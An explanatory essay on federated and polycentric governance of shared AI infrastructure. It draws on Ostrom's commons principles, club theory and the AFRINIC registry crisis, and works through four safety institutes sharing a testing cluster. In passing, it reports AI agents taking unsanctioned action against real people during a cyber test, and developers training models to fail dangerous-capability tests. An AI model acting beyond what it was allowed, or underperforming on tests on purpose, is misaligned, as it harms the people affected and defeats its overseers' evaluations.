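# Federated and polycentric governance of shared AI infrastructure

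## What do federated and polycentric governance mean?

In federated governance, independent members give a common body defined powers and keep the rest. In polycentric governance, several formally independent decision-making centres govern while taking account of one another, with or without a common body. Political scientists developed both ideas by studying states, cities, rivers and fisheries. The ideas are relevant to AI because some of the resources needed to build and test models are expensive, and several governments, companies or universities may want to share them without merging into one organisation. Such shared AI infrastructure includes computing clusters, test software, private test sets and incident records.

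Both definitions depend on authority, which Hooghe, Marks and Schakel (2020), in *Multilevel governance*, define as the competence to make binding decisions that people regard as legitimate. A body that only gives advice has no authority in this sense. Much about a proposed joint institution therefore depends on who can make rules that bind the others and who can leave.

Suppose four AI safety institutes want to share a testing cluster, a large bank of chips for running evaluations. The institutes are government-backed technical bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks, and evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Institute A pays 45 percent of the cost, B 30, C 15 and D 10. Each keeps its own staff, laws and right to publish. So far they share only the machine. They haven't settled whose tests run first, whether the other three can outvote D, or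 what happens to the chips if A leaves.

### An argument about Los Angeles

By 1961, a common complaint was that American metropolitan areas had "too many governments and not enough government." Cities, counties and special districts overlapped, and reformers wanted to merge them into one large unit. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren (1961) objected that the reformers had condemned this patchwork before studying it, and proposed studying it as a "polycentric political system".

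They used "polycentric" to mean "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other." They thought it was an empirical question in each case whether such centres actually act independently or form a system. Governments form a system to the extent that they take each other into account when competing, sign contracts, work jointly, or use some mechanism to resolve their conflicts. The 1961 article calls these "central mechanisms", but the version reprinted in Vincent Ostrom (1991), *The Meaning of American Federalism*, has "mediating mechanisms". Under either wording, a polycentric order can have a common body but doesn't need one.

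The argument for having many centres is about scale. Each public good affects a different set of people, and these sets vary enormously in size. A playground affects a neighbourhood. Pasadena's smog problem covered an area far larger than the city, so the city could not control it, and the job moved to county districts and then increasingly to the state of California. A government that covers less area than the problem can't solve it, while one that covers much more gives a say to people with no stake in it, as when a city of three million plans a local playground.

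None of this proves that many governments work better than one, and Ostrom and colleagues did not think anyone could judge that in advance. Vincent Ostrom (1972) later wrote in *Polycentricity* that, to be efficient, a polycentric system needs units whose size matches the reach of what they provide, cooperation between units where a joint effort benefits them all, and some way of dealing with conflicts.

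He also admitted that he and his co-authors had neglected the common rules within which all these governments operated. To correct this, he drew on Michael Polanyi, who had used the term in essays published in 1951. Polanyi's polycentric order consists of many elements that act independently and adjust to one another within a general system of rules. The omission is easy to understand because California already had such rules. When water suppliers there quarrelled over the underground basins they all pumped from, they went to the state courts, whose decisions supplied many of the basic policies for the region's water. Four national institutes have no such court above them. If they want a court, an arbitrator, or even an agreed procedure for disputes over queue times, they will have to set it up themselves.

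### Where the terms overlap and where they part

Most federated arrangements are polycentric. Vincent Ostrom argued that Alexander Hamilton and James Madison, who defended the draft United States constitution in *The Federalist*, had conceived of a polycentric government without having a word for it. *Federalism as an institutional doctrine* (Da Silva, 2023) gives a minimal test for federalism, which is that at least two bodies each have the final say over at least one subject and nobody else may override their decisions on it.

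A polycentric system need not be federated. Two cities that watch each other's taxes and compete for residents form a polycentric order without any common body. A system that is federal in name may also not be federal in practice. The Soviet Union was formally a union of republics, but as Vincent Ostrom pointed out, the Communist party leadership ran it as an autocracy. "Federated" also has a separate use in computing. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, describes federated learning as training a shared model without pooling the raw data, so it is a training technique and not a form of governance.

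A federation in the strict sense is narrower than federated governance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) describes it as a territorial division of power in which both levels of government act directly on citizens. The division is typically set out in a constitution that neither the common government nor a member can alter alone. A confederation has a weaker centre, which uses only the powers its members have delegated. Members can typically leave lawfully and veto many decisions, and the centre's decisions bind the members but do not directly bind their citizens. When independent states or rival companies set up a body for a technical purpose, it will usually be closer to a confederation, as the four institutes' cluster certainly is.

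Hamilton thought this kind of weakness fatal. Under the Articles of Confederation, which joined the American states before the constitution took effect in 1789, Congress could pass resolutions but could not enforce them. He held that a body with no power to enforce its decisions on individuals was not a government, and Vincent Ostrom extends the point to the United Nations. The four institutes want a machine and some rules for using it, not a government, and a weak centre may be the only kind that all four would accept. But Hamilton's objection still applies if the institutes jointly conclude that a company's model is unsafe. Their agreement can oblige A, B, C and D to act on the finding, but not the company, which answers to the law of the country where it operates.

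Federations and joint technical bodies also differ in how many functions they take on. Hooghe and Marks (2003), in *Unraveling the Central State, but How?*, separate general-purpose jurisdictions from task-specific ones. General-purpose jurisdictions, the kind found in federalism, bundle many functions and nest inside one another, so each citizen belongs to exactly one town, one region and one country. Task-specific jurisdictions do a single job, such as monitoring the water of one river. Their memberships overlap, and they form and dissolve as demand changes. In the late 1970s, seven overlapping jurisdictions ran public transport around San Francisco Bay. Donald Chisholm, who studied how they dealt with one another, argued that the arrangement worked well.

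A testing cluster is task-specific. C could belong to it, stay out of a shared incident database, and join D in a third venture with different partners. The federal split between powers that members delegate and powers that they keep applies to such a body, but most other elements of federal theory, such as territory, citizens and elections, do not.

### Four ways to run a service

Southern California also supplies working examples of the main alternatives, because its cities had to get water and policing from somewhere.

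Los Angeles built the first major aqueduct into the region on its own, then required neighbouring communities that wanted the water to give up their separate governments through annexation or consolidation. This was a stark form of central authority, because one city government made the rules and a community that had dissolved itself could not later withdraw. The policy provoked enough opposition to block any further scheme that lacked consent. Ostrom and colleagues accepted that a single large authority suits harbours, airports and imported water, but thought it clumsy at small tasks. In their example, residents might wait two or three years for a better pavement even when they were paying for it.

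The next big aqueduct, from the Colorado River, was a joint project. Los Angeles and the other cities negotiated through the League of California Cities, which served as neutral ground, and then formed the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California to build and operate the aqueduct. This arrangement is federated because the district has powers over imported water while the cities continue to govern themselves.

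Lakewood, which became a city in 1954, took a third approach and bought its municipal services from Los Angeles County. The county set a price for a standard unit of policing, which was one patrol car on continuous duty with its support services. A city under this plan chooses its level of service, and it can change supplier or do the work itself. Neither side can impose a rule that the other hasn't agreed to. But the employees answer to the supplier, and the city's officials may find out less about what is happening on their streets.

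The loosest arrangement was the Southern California Water Coordinating Conference, which met under the auspices of the Los Angeles Chamber of Commerce. It existed because the Water District couldn't speak for areas outside its membership. The conference could not bind anyone. Its proposals needed near-unanimity and then ratification by each official agency, so every participant held a veto. Members still had a reason to agree, because the state legislature could decide for them if they failed, and they wanted to avoid that. A network of sovereign states has no legislature above it, so it needs another source of pressure to agree.

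For the four institutes and their cluster, the alternatives come out like this:

| Form | Who can make a binding rule? | Who can leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Single central authority | The authority alone; A, B, C and D become its branches | No branch, unless the authority lets it go |
| Federated body | A common board, on the matters that the four have handed over | Any member, on the terms of the founding agreement; in a strict federation, usually nobody acting alone |
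| Service by contract (A owns the cluster and sells hours) | Buyer and seller together, for the length of the contract | Either side, when the contract ends |
| Loose network | Nobody; each institute has to adopt a proposal for itself | Anyone, at any time |

Under the contract, B, C and D would become A's customers. They could buy elsewhere but would have no vote on how A runs the machine, and their freedom to leave would be worth very little if nobody else sold a comparable service. The cost shares also change meaning from row to row. D's 10 percent is a price under a contract, but in a federated body it raises the question of how much say D should get in return.

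### From cities to commons

Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife, also came to the subject by studying water in California. Her early research followed public and private water producers who were overdrawing a coastal groundwater basin while seawater seeped in. Such a basin is a common-pool resource, meaning that users are hard to exclude and each use reduces what is left.

The best-known argument that such resources must fail comes from Garrett Hardin, who in 1968 described a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain but bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, so each herder keeps adding animals until the pasture is gone. The same reasoning applies to an unregulated cluster. Suppose an extra test run is worth 10 to the institute that launches it, but the delays do 5 in damage to each of the four institutes, or 20 in total. The institute launches the run because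 it gains 5 overall, but the group loses 10. In general, if an action is worth *b* to one of *n* equal users and does total damage *c*, the user gains whenever *b* is greater than *c*/*n*, but the group loses whenever *b* is less than *c*. The gap between those two thresholds widens as users join. Hardin's readers concluded that only private ownership or outside coercion could save a commons.

Elinor Ostrom replied in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that Hardin had described open access, where no rule limits anyone. Many pastures, fisheries, forests and irrigation systems belong to groups that have a known membership and make their own rules, and Garrido-Merchán recounts that some of them have lasted for centuries. Hardin later limited his claim of inevitable ruin to an "unmanaged commons" in an encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*.

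She first looked for particular rules that separated the survivors from the failures, and gave up, because the rules that worked in one place didn't work in another. What the survivors shared was more general. She set it out as eight design principles, which most later field studies support:

1. **Boundaries.** Everyone knows what the shared resource is and who may use it.
2. **Fit.** The rules suit local conditions, and what members may take matches what they put in.
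3. **Collective choice.** Most of the people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
4. **Monitoring.** Those who check on the resource and its users are users themselves, or answer to the users.
5. **Graduated sanctions.** Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious breaches.
6. **Conflict resolution.** Members can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. **Recognition.** Outside governments let the members make their own rules.
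8. **Nesting.** Where the resource is part of a larger system, members organise these tasks in several layers.

The eighth principle connects the work on commons back to the work on cities, because nested layers with their own powers are a polycentric system.

Garrido-Merchán applies all eight principles to AI data, models and computing power, and calls the move a wager. That seems right, because a cluster differs from a fishery. Its operator can shut a user out by cancelling a password, and a clogged queue clears by the end of the week, whereas a collapsed fish stock may never recover. The seventh principle also needs some adapting, because it assumes a government above the users. The four institutes have no common government, though each has a ministry at home that could forbid it to follow the cluster's rules. The institutes have made a start on the first principle, since they know what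 the machine is and who is paying for it. They are only halfway to the second, because D knows that it owes 10 percent of the cost but hasn't yet been told how many hours that buys.

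## Which parts of AI infrastructure can be shared, and with what rights?

The rules that members need depend on what they are sharing. When D uses an hour on the cluster, A, B and C can't use that hour, so D has good reason to ask how many hours its 10 percent gives it. D has no reason to ask the same about test software, because all four institutes can run it at once without interfering with each other.

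### Two tests for sorting resources

Economists sort resources by subtractability, Vincent and Elinor Ostrom's term for whether one person's use leaves less for others, and by excludability, which is whether anyone can keep outsiders away. Together, these properties give four kinds of goods. An apple is a private good, because eating it uses it up and its owner can refuse to share. Fish in a large lake are a common-pool resource, like California's groundwater. A fenced swimming pool is a club good, which members can share until it becomes crowded. A weather forecast on the radio is a public good, because listeners don't use it up and nobody can stop them listening.

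A good can move between these categories. According to *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2020), the Ostroms treated both properties as matters of degree, and how far anyone can exclude outsiders depends on the technology and institutions of the time. A fence, a password or a new law can make a public good more like a club good.

The testing cluster can be classed as different types of good, depending on the unit considered and how busy the cluster is. A single chip-hour is close to a private good, since it is gone once somebody uses it and the operator can refuse to sell it. When half the chips are idle, the cluster is a club good, because outsiders are excluded and an extra job delays nobody. When the queue fills up, outsiders are still excluded, but members' jobs delay one another, as herders' cattle compete for grass in Hardin's pasture, until the members agree on quotas.

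### Five rights

"Shared" is also too vague a word for what the four institutes have to settle, because control over a resource comes in pieces. Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom (1992), in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, separated five rights that the users of a resource may hold:

- Access is the right to enter the resource. On the cluster, this means having an account.
- Withdrawal is the right to take something from it, such as fish, water or chip-hours.
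- Management is the right to regulate use and make improvements, for example by ordering the queue or adding chips.
- Exclusion is the right to decide who gets access and whether they may pass it on.
- Alienation is the right to sell or lease the rights of management and exclusion.

Someone with only access and withdrawal rights uses the resource under rules that other people make. The other three rights let their holder help make the rules, a difference Schlager and Ostrom consider crucial.

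In fisheries, the rights tend to build up in order, which gives four positions. An authorised user has only access and withdrawal. Alaska's salmon and herring fishers are in this position. They can sell their permits freely, but a commission decides how many permits there are. A claimant can also manage the fishery. The net fishers of Jambudwip, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have rules about where each crew may set its net but no authority to turn new crews away. A proprietor can also exclude people, as Newfoundland's cod fishers do when they share out fishing spots by a lottery that only locals may enter. An owner can also sell the position, like the lobster fishers of Ascension Bay in Mexico, who trade their plots with one another.

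The lobster grounds of Maine give some idea of what the right to exclude others is worth. The state owns the grounds and anyone with a licence may legally fish there, but in practice the fishers of many harbours claimed the nearby grounds and cut intruders' traps. Wilson and Acheson compared three well-defended grounds with three adjoining ones whose boundaries had become porous. Schlager and Ostrom report that each trap on the defended grounds caught 60 percent more lobsters, and the stock was 22 to 50 percent denser, depending on the season. Fishers there earned an average of $22,929 a year, against $16,449 on the others.

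The income figures cover only 27 people, and the grounds were not randomly assigned, so some of the gap may exist because the defended grounds were already better or easier to defend. But the results are all in the same direction, and there is a plausible mechanism. People who can keep newcomers out also keep the benefits of their own restraint, which gives them a reason to work out rules.

A right can disappear when its holders stop enforcing it, as happened on the same coast. After 1920, lobstermen put motors on their boats and could reach grounds that had been too far away. In southern Maine, lobstermen from the harbours on the open sea found it too burdensome to keep cutting outsiders' traps, so they let the outsiders in.

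### Five AI resources

A joint safety body is an organisation through which several independent bodies test AI systems, set safety standards or share safety information. The resources it might want to share differ greatly on both tests, and so do the rights its members could hold.

| Resource | Does use leave less for others? | Can the holders keep outsiders out? | Rights that members can hold together |
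|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Yes, when the machine is busy | Yes, by closing accounts | All five, if they own the machine |
| Test software such as Inspect | No, although someone has to maintain it | Not once it is open source | Access and use, along with everyone else, and management of a common version |
| Private test set | Copying takes nothing away, but each new reader puts the secrecy at risk | Yes, until it leaks | All five, though they can't undo a sale or a leak |
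| Access to an unreleased model | Yes, to the extent that tests take up the company's chips and staff | The company can | Access and use, on the company's terms |
| Incident reports | No | Yes, until publication | Access and use, and management of what a report must contain |

Inspect is the easiest of these to share. It is a toolkit for building and scoring evaluations, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made open source in May 2024. UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change or sell the software. UK AISI has therefore permanently given up exclusion for the versions already released. It still manages the official version, but this gives it little control over other developers, who can write extensions as separate packages, as described in the documentation for UK AISI's *Inspect*, or take a copy and develop it independently.

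The institute got help in return for giving up that control. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* counts more than 240 contributors to the toolkit, and a companion collection holds over 200 ready-made evaluations. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has built its own platform on top of Inspect and contributes code. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had already run tens of thousands of samples on its own software when it decided to switch to Inspect. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists avoiding duplicated work as one reason for the switch.

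Any number of people can also read an incident report without using it up. In 2026, for example, UK AISI published one about AI agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cyber test. But a company that expects embarrassment or a lawsuit may stop writing reports, so members may want to let whoever writes a report limit who reads it.

### Why a leaked test loses its value

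A private test set is as easy to copy as Inspect, but publishing it would ruin it. Testers use a model's score on a few hundred problems to estimate how it would do on others of the same kind. Once the questions get into the model's training data, it can reproduce memorized answers instead of solving the problems, so the score is no longer a valid estimate.

If a model can solve a share *p* of the kind of problems on a test and has memorised a share *s* of the test, it will score about *p* + *s*(1 − *p*). A model that can solve half the problems and has memorised 40 percent of the test will score 70 percent. With the same share memorised, a model that can solve 90 percent will score 94 percent. A leak therefore raises the scores of weak models most and makes them look closer to strong ones. In tests for dangerous abilities, a leak can also make scores too low, because a developer who knows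 the questions can train a model to refuse or fail those in particular.

Sharing a test set and running it both use up some of its secrecy. If each institute that holds the questions has a 5 percent risk of leaking them in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that they stay secret for the year is 95 percent with one holder, 81 percent with four, and 60 percent with ten. Testing a model on a company's servers also means sending the company the questions. Nobody can recall a leaked question, and an institute expelled from the group still knows what was in the test.

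### Why members can't share a company's model

Garrido-Merchán describes the developer's choice as a range, from letting outsiders only send queries through an interface, to giving approved parties the weights (the numbers that a model has learned in training), to publishing the weights for anyone to run. Until it publishes them, the company keeps the rights of management, exclusion and alienation, and an institute that tests the model is an authorised user, in much the same position as an Alaskan salmon fisher. The institute can't pass those rights on to others because it never had them.

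If a company permits institute A to test an unreleased model, A can't give institute D access, whatever the four institutes have agreed among themselves. The company could offer a contract that admits all four, just as Alaska lets fishers sell their permits, but it could leave that clause out of the next contract. A government could change this by law, though only for companies within its jurisdiction.

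The institutes can pool their own work, such as questions, methods and any findings their contracts let them pass on. They can also test a model together if each has access to it. In 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities.

### Is each layer of AI a commons?

Some writers would call all of these resources commons. Garrido-Merchán divides AI into five layers that a community could hold together: data, compute (the processing capacity for training, running and testing models), models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy. The knowledge layer includes benchmarks, documentation standards and open software. Crossing the five layers with Elinor Ostrom's eight design principles gives a grid of 40 cells, and each real institution covers some of the cells. The argument for using Ostrom's principles is that every layer is subtractable,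 meaning that one party's use leaves less for others, in some way that matters for governance.

Energy and compute are rivalrous, because a kilowatt-hour or chip-hour that one user takes is unavailable to others. But a common-pool resource must also be hard to exclude people from, and Garrido-Merchán accepts that compute is easy to meter and to deny to users.

The case for treating data as subtractable is weaker. Copying a dataset doesn't diminish it, so Garrido-Merchán points to the scarce labour of cleaning it, documenting it and keeping track of consent. By that standard, almost anything that needs upkeep would count as subtractable, even the light from a lighthouse, which ships don't use up, because the keeper's hours are scarce. An unmaintained dataset deteriorates however few people use it, and too little upkeep is the usual problem with public goods. The same applies to open software.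 No number of users can exhaust published model weights, so for models Garrido-Merchán turns to the developer's choice of how to release them, which concerns who has power over the model and not a resource that use can deplete. Test questions fit the claim much better, because training a model on them spoils them for everyone else.

Garrido-Merchán's scheme can withstand these objections because it defines a commons-governed institution by who makes the decisions, regardless of the type of resource. If the four institutes run their cluster jointly under their own rules, they have a commons in this sense, even though the machine is a club good. An open-weight model is not necessarily a commons, because anyone can download it without gaining a say over the next version.

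Garrido-Merchán also argues that pooling a single layer is fragile, because someone can shut the members out at another. The four institutes could own their cluster and still have nothing to run on it if the companies withheld their models. The support for this is one author's reading of published cases, including a four-point score for how well developed each cell of the grid is, which Garrido-Merchán presents as "a map, not a measurement." The scores are lowest for energy and for graduated sanctions, since most of these arrangements can do little short of expulsion to a member who takes without contributing.

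### The cluster as a club

The cluster is better described as a club good. In *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, Buchanan (1965) asked how many people should share a good. For a purely private good, the answer is one person or household, and for a purely public good, there is no upper limit. He focused on the goods in between, and his main example was a swimming pool.

A new member makes a club more crowded but also pays part of the cost. The existing members should admit newcomers as long as the saving is larger than the loss from crowding, and the best size is where the two are equal. Buchanan writes this as *u*<sub>N</sub>/*u*<sub>r</sub> = *f*<sub>N</sub>/*f*<sub>r</sub>, where *N* is the number of members and *r* stands for money. The left side is the change in a member's benefit, measured in money, when one more person joins, and the right side is the change in that member's cost. Both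 are normally negative.

Suppose the cluster costs 80 a year, the members split the bill equally, and each gets a benefit of 100 minus 5 for every member in the queue, itself included. Each member then gains 100 − 5*N* − 80/*N*, which is 58.3 with three members, 60 with four and 59 with five. The best club size is four, because a fifth institute would cut each member's bill by 4, from 20 to 16, but the added delays would reduce each member's benefit by 5.

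The best number of members depends on the size of the machine. As Essential Scholars (2023) explains, Buchanan solved for the best membership and the best facility together, because a bigger swimming pool is more pleasant but needs more people to pay for it. Suppose a cluster twice as large costs 144 and halves the delays to 2.5 per member. The best membership is then eight, and each member gains 62, whereas the original four would gain only 54 each if they bought the larger machine on their own. They should therefore consider adding a second group of members before they order the chips.

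The same reasoning applies to the other resources. For a test set, crowding means that each additional holder raises the risk of a leak, which argues for very few holders. A new user of Inspect takes nothing from existing users and may contribute code, so the best club includes everyone. Buchanan remarks that even a club of everyone is too small for a purely public good.

His simplest case assumes identical members with equal shares, which does not describe A and D, although the general theory allows for unequal sharing. He also limits the theory to people who join for the good itself and not for each other's company, so it leaves out the diplomatic reasons for which governments may well admit a partner. The theory determines how many members there should be but not who makes decisions once they have joined, so the four institutes would still have to divide the five rights.

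### The case for opening infrastructure widely

A club serves its members, but much of the value of safety testing goes to outsiders. In *An Economic Theory of Infrastructure and Commons Management*, Frischmann (2005) argues for giving outsiders access. He defines infrastructure as a resource that many people can use at once, at least up to a point, that they want mainly as an input to something else, and that they use to make a wide range of things, including public goods and things that have no market. Roads, lakes, ideas and the internet all meet this definition.

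Frischmann compares two rankings of a resource's uses, one by what users would pay and one by what the uses are worth to society. The rankings should nearly match where users produce ordinary private goods, but they may be far apart where users produce public goods. Suppose a university team could use the cluster to find a flaw that endangers the users of every major model. Almost all the benefit would go to people who never pay the team, so it can't bid much for chip-hours. A company that wants to refine a product can bid more, even if the result matters less to everyone else. A market allocates by what users would pay, while an official handing out subsidies has to guess at social value. Opening the resource to everyone on the same terms avoids both problems, though Frischmann admits that it is a blunt method.

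He doesn't recommend it for everything. When a resource can get crowded, somebody has to pay for more capacity or put up with delays. The delays can fall on everyone or on one group, as when a city keeps big lorries off the motorway at rush hour. The four institutes could similarly let outside researchers run jobs only when chips are idle, at almost no cost to themselves. If the institutes needed to expand, private investors who paid for the new capacity might want control over access in return.

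Inspect easily meets Frischmann's definition, but a private test set doesn't, because opening it to everyone would ruin it as a test. Open access to compute raises a further difficulty, because harm can spill over to other people as well as benefits. Frischmann's case for open access rests on those benefits, and he defines it as access regardless of who the users are or what they intend to do, so an open cluster would also serve someone who wanted to build a dangerous model.

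### Dividing the rights among A, B, C and D

Suppose the four institutes own the cluster together, it stands in A's data centre, and B has written a private test set that all of them want to use. A workable division might look like this:

| Right | Cluster | Private test set |
|---|---|---|
| Access | All four, and outside researchers when chips are idle | A few named staff at B and C |
| Withdrawal | All four, within their quotas of hours | All four get scores, but A and D never see the questions |
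| Management | A board on which all four sit | B and C, who write, check and retire questions |
| Exclusion | The board; no member can admit or expel anyone alone | All four; any of them can veto a new reader |
| Alienation | The four jointly | Nobody |

Each institute is a proprietor of the cluster, and only the four together are its owner. D can't sell its seat on the board, but it could sell spare hours to C if the board's rules allowed it, because hours fall under the right of withdrawal and selling them gives C no extra say in how the cluster is run.

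The test set needs a more unusual arrangement, in which A and D can get scores from a test they never read. In a fishery, as Schlager and Ostrom point out, a right to withdraw means little without a right to enter, since nobody can catch fish in water they may not reach. Keeping the questions at two institutes instead of four raises the chance of a year without a leak from 81 to 90 percent, on the earlier figures, but A and D then have to trust that the questions are good. B and C could make this easier by publishing the questions they retire, so that A and D can at least check the quality of the old ones.

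The table also leaves out who actually controls the machine. Schlager and Ostrom distinguish rights that the law recognises from rights that people simply exercise, like those of the Maine harbours over grounds that belonged to the state. The agreement gives the board the right of exclusion, but the machine is in A's building and A's staff have the master password. In a serious quarrel, A could lock out the other three without the board's approval. B, C and D would be safer if the operator worked for the board instead of for A.

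## How do independent bodies run common infrastructure today?

An agreement can give power to a common board while somebody else controls the machine, the bank account or the company papers. The master password in A's building is a small example of this problem, which older organisations have met on a larger scale. Four organisations outside AI have run common infrastructure long enough to face serious difficulties: the regional registries that hand out internet addresses, the computer security forum FIRST, the physics laboratory CERN, and Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites. They differ in who owns the infrastructure, what the centre decides and what the members keep, and these differences strongly affected what happened when members fell out.

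### The internet's address registries

Every device on the internet needs an IP address, and every network needs a number that identifies it to other networks. If two networks used the same addresses, traffic could go to the wrong one, so someone has to record who holds what. Five regional internet registries keep these records, each for an area of roughly continental size. The Address Supporting Organization (ASO) represents them within ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and numbers. Europe's registry dates from 1992 and Africa's, the youngest, from 2005 (ASO, 2026).

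Each registry is a non-profit association. The companies, universities and public bodies that hold its addresses pay its fees and elect its board. The registry owns its offices and servers, but ICANN (2025) insisted in an open letter to the government of Mauritius that the addresses are not any registry's assets. In ICANN's view, a registry only distributes them, under policies its region has made.

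ICANN is at the centre of this system but has narrow powers. It decides which bodies to recognise as registries and oversees the office that issues them large blocks of addresses. A global policy on addresses needs the agreement of ICANN and all five registries, so any registry can veto one. Each registry makes the rules on who gets addresses in its region, sets its own fees and hires its own staff. This is a loose, confederal form of federated governance, and writers who want AI governance to resemble the internet's often have such bodies in mind.

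ICANN's *ICP-2* (2001), which the three registries of the time drafted at ICANN's request, sets ten criteria for joining the system. A new registry must be the only one in a large region and show that a very substantial majority of the region's internet providers support it. It must also make policy in open meetings, treat everyone who uses its services equally, run as a non-profit and keep proper records. The document doesn't explain how to remove a registry that stops meeting the criteria, which did no harm until one of the registries broke down.

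### The crisis at AFRINIC

AFRINIC, the African registry, is a Mauritian company. Starting in 2013, it issued four blocks totalling 6,291,456 IPv4 addresses to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company owned by the businessman Lu Heng. Only about 4.3 billion of these older addresses can exist, and companies now buy and sell them. CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry* recounts that AFRINIC tried to take the addresses back in 2021, but Cloud Innovation obtained a court order that stopped it.

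The lawsuits reflect a disagreement about alienation, the last of Schlager and Ostrom's five rights. AFRINIC gives addresses to networks in its region according to need. The Number Resource Society, an advocacy group with ties to Lu Heng, wants holders to have something like title deeds to their addresses. AFRINIC would then work like a land registry, which records sales but doesn't decide who needs the land.

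The lawsuits damaged the registry's governance more than its technical service. Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AfriNIC’s Governance Turmoil?* (2025) reports that they froze AFRINIC's bank account and kept it from making policy or holding elections. AFRINIC had no board from 2022. In September 2023 the Supreme Court of Mauritius appointed a receiver to preserve the company's assets and organise the election of a new board. The present receiver, Gowtamsingh Dabee, was appointed in February 2025, according to CircleID's *Who Still Governs Africa’s Internet Resources?*

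The receiver first tried to hold an election in June 2025, but it failed. ICANN's letter lists what went wrong. The committee that vetted candidates had no representative from AFRINIC's region. Members may carry only five proxies each, but the organisers accepted unlimited powers of attorney from people who came to vote in person. At least one of these was unauthorised. The organisers suspended the election, resumed it hours later without notice, and then annulled it.

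Before the vote, ICANN had asked the court that controlled AFRINIC to replace the committee. ICANN had recognised AFRINIC as the registry for Africa, but the judge held that it had no standing to bring the case. The judge also held that ICANN was not acting "reasonably and responsibly", since its request would delay the election of a board. The Internet Governance Project agreed and called the intervention an overreach. The election was annulled a few days later, which suggests that ICANN was right to worry about it, although the immediate problem was the powers of attorney, not the committee.

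In July 2025 Cloud Innovation asked the same court to dissolve AFRINIC, arguing that only liquidation could protect the networks that depend on it. ICANN replied that one member among more than 2,000 was trying to take control of the registry for its own commercial ends. A week after the application became public, the prime minister of Mauritius announced an official investigation of AFRINIC. According to the South African internet providers' association, this gave the registry some legal protection in the meantime (ISPA, 2025). A national government therefore protected a regional institution that neither ICANN nor the other four registries had the power to protect.

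AFRINIC's members elected a board in September 2025, and the receiver applied the next month to end his mandate, according to a joint statement published by AFRINIC. *Who manages the infrastructure powering Africa's digital future?* (Otieno, 2026) describes a registry with 2,625 members that is completing its return to self-government and will have a new chief executive in January 2027. Otieno is AFRINIC's public relations manager, and the recovery is less complete than this account suggests, because the receiver was still acting for the company in November 2026. *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register* (Nkosi, 2026) reports that the receiver had served notice on the Registrar of Companies to remove Cloud Innovation from AFRINIC's register of members.

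That entry matters because company law may give a member on the register rights that an ordinary holder of addresses lacks. Cloud Innovation relies on a court order of 11 June 2025 that directed the registrar to add its name. Eight days later, the court accepted in the election case that an earlier entry had been an error. More than a year afterwards, the two sides still disagree about who the company's members are. Elinor Ostrom's first design principle, that everyone should know who belongs, is hard to satisfy when an organisation has one list of members under its own rules and another under national law.

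The petition to dissolve AFRINIC is also still open. CircleID's commentator expects a hearing in February 2027, citing a judge and other sources he doesn't name, but no published order confirms the date. The court gave ICANN leave to intervene on 14 May 2026, according to CircleID's *The Cavalry Has Finally Arrived*, which welcomes the decision.

African networks kept using their addresses throughout the dispute. When the new board took office, NRO (2025), the joint body of the five registries, thanked AFRINIC's staff for keeping it running over the previous three years. The NRO is sympathetic to AFRINIC, but nobody in the dispute claims that the registry stopped working. A technical service with clear routines and loyal staff can apparently run for years without a board. During that time, however, AFRINIC couldn't change its policies and had no elected leaders to defend it.

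### The rules that followed

Two months after the court appointed the first receiver, the registries asked for a review of the 2001 criteria. The Address Supporting Organization's council, whose members come from all five regions, delivered its recommended text in July 2026. NRO's *Process for the review of ICP-2 and Timeline*, last updated in September, still listed approval and adoption as upcoming in the last quarter of the year.

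The ASO AC's draft *Governance Document for the Recognition, Operation, and Derecognition of Regional Internet Registries* would require an audit of each registry at least every five years. Between audits, ICANN could review a particular failing on its own initiative or at the request of either a majority of the other registries or a group of the registry's own members. The group would have to include 15 percent of the members or 1,000, whichever is fewer. At AFRINIC's present size that means 394 members. Each company counts as one member however many votes it has, so Cloud Innovation couldn't request a review alone.

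If one of the five registries can't provide its services, ICANN and at least two-thirds of the others (three of the four) could appoint an emergency operator for up to 90 days, and could then renew the appointment. The final step is derecognition, which ends a registry's role in its region. Under the draft, repair takes priority over removal, so the registry would first get a plan and a reasonable time to fix the problem. After that, ICANN could remove it only with the support of three of the other four. Neither ICANN nor the registries could take either step alone. NRO's *Recommended Draft RIR Governance Document, Rationale Report, and Next Steps* adds that nobody could amend the rules while an emergency arrangement or a proposal for derecognition was pending, which would keep a majority from changing the procedure during a case.

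The draft's emergency clause would not have helped AFRINIC, because it depends on a failure of service and AFRINIC's staff kept the service going. A review would have fitted better, because the draft requires an elected board in effective control, and AFRINIC had none between 2022 and 2025. But a rehabilitation plan can't unfreeze a bank account or dismiss a receiver. The draft also requires every registry to have its headquarters in its own region and accept the supervision of a competent court, so AFRINIC would remain under Mauritian law. If ICANN and the other registries derecognised a registry in receivership, they would depend on a court-appointed official to hand over its data.

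The most useful change may be a modest requirement that each registry regularly share its records and systems with an emergency operator, before any crisis. In June 2025 ICANN asked the receiver about the state of AFRINIC's backups, and three weeks later it was still waiting for an answer. The question would have been much less urgent if there had been a current copy elsewhere. The same holds for the four institutes. If B keeps an up-to-date copy of the test software, job records and results from the cluster in A's building, the others will still have their work after a quarrel with A, even though they lose their chip-hours.

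### FIRST, a forum that commands nobody

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) is made up of teams that deal with break-ins and computer viruses for companies, universities and governments. It has much less to lose in a dispute, because its members share warnings and methods but very little equipment.

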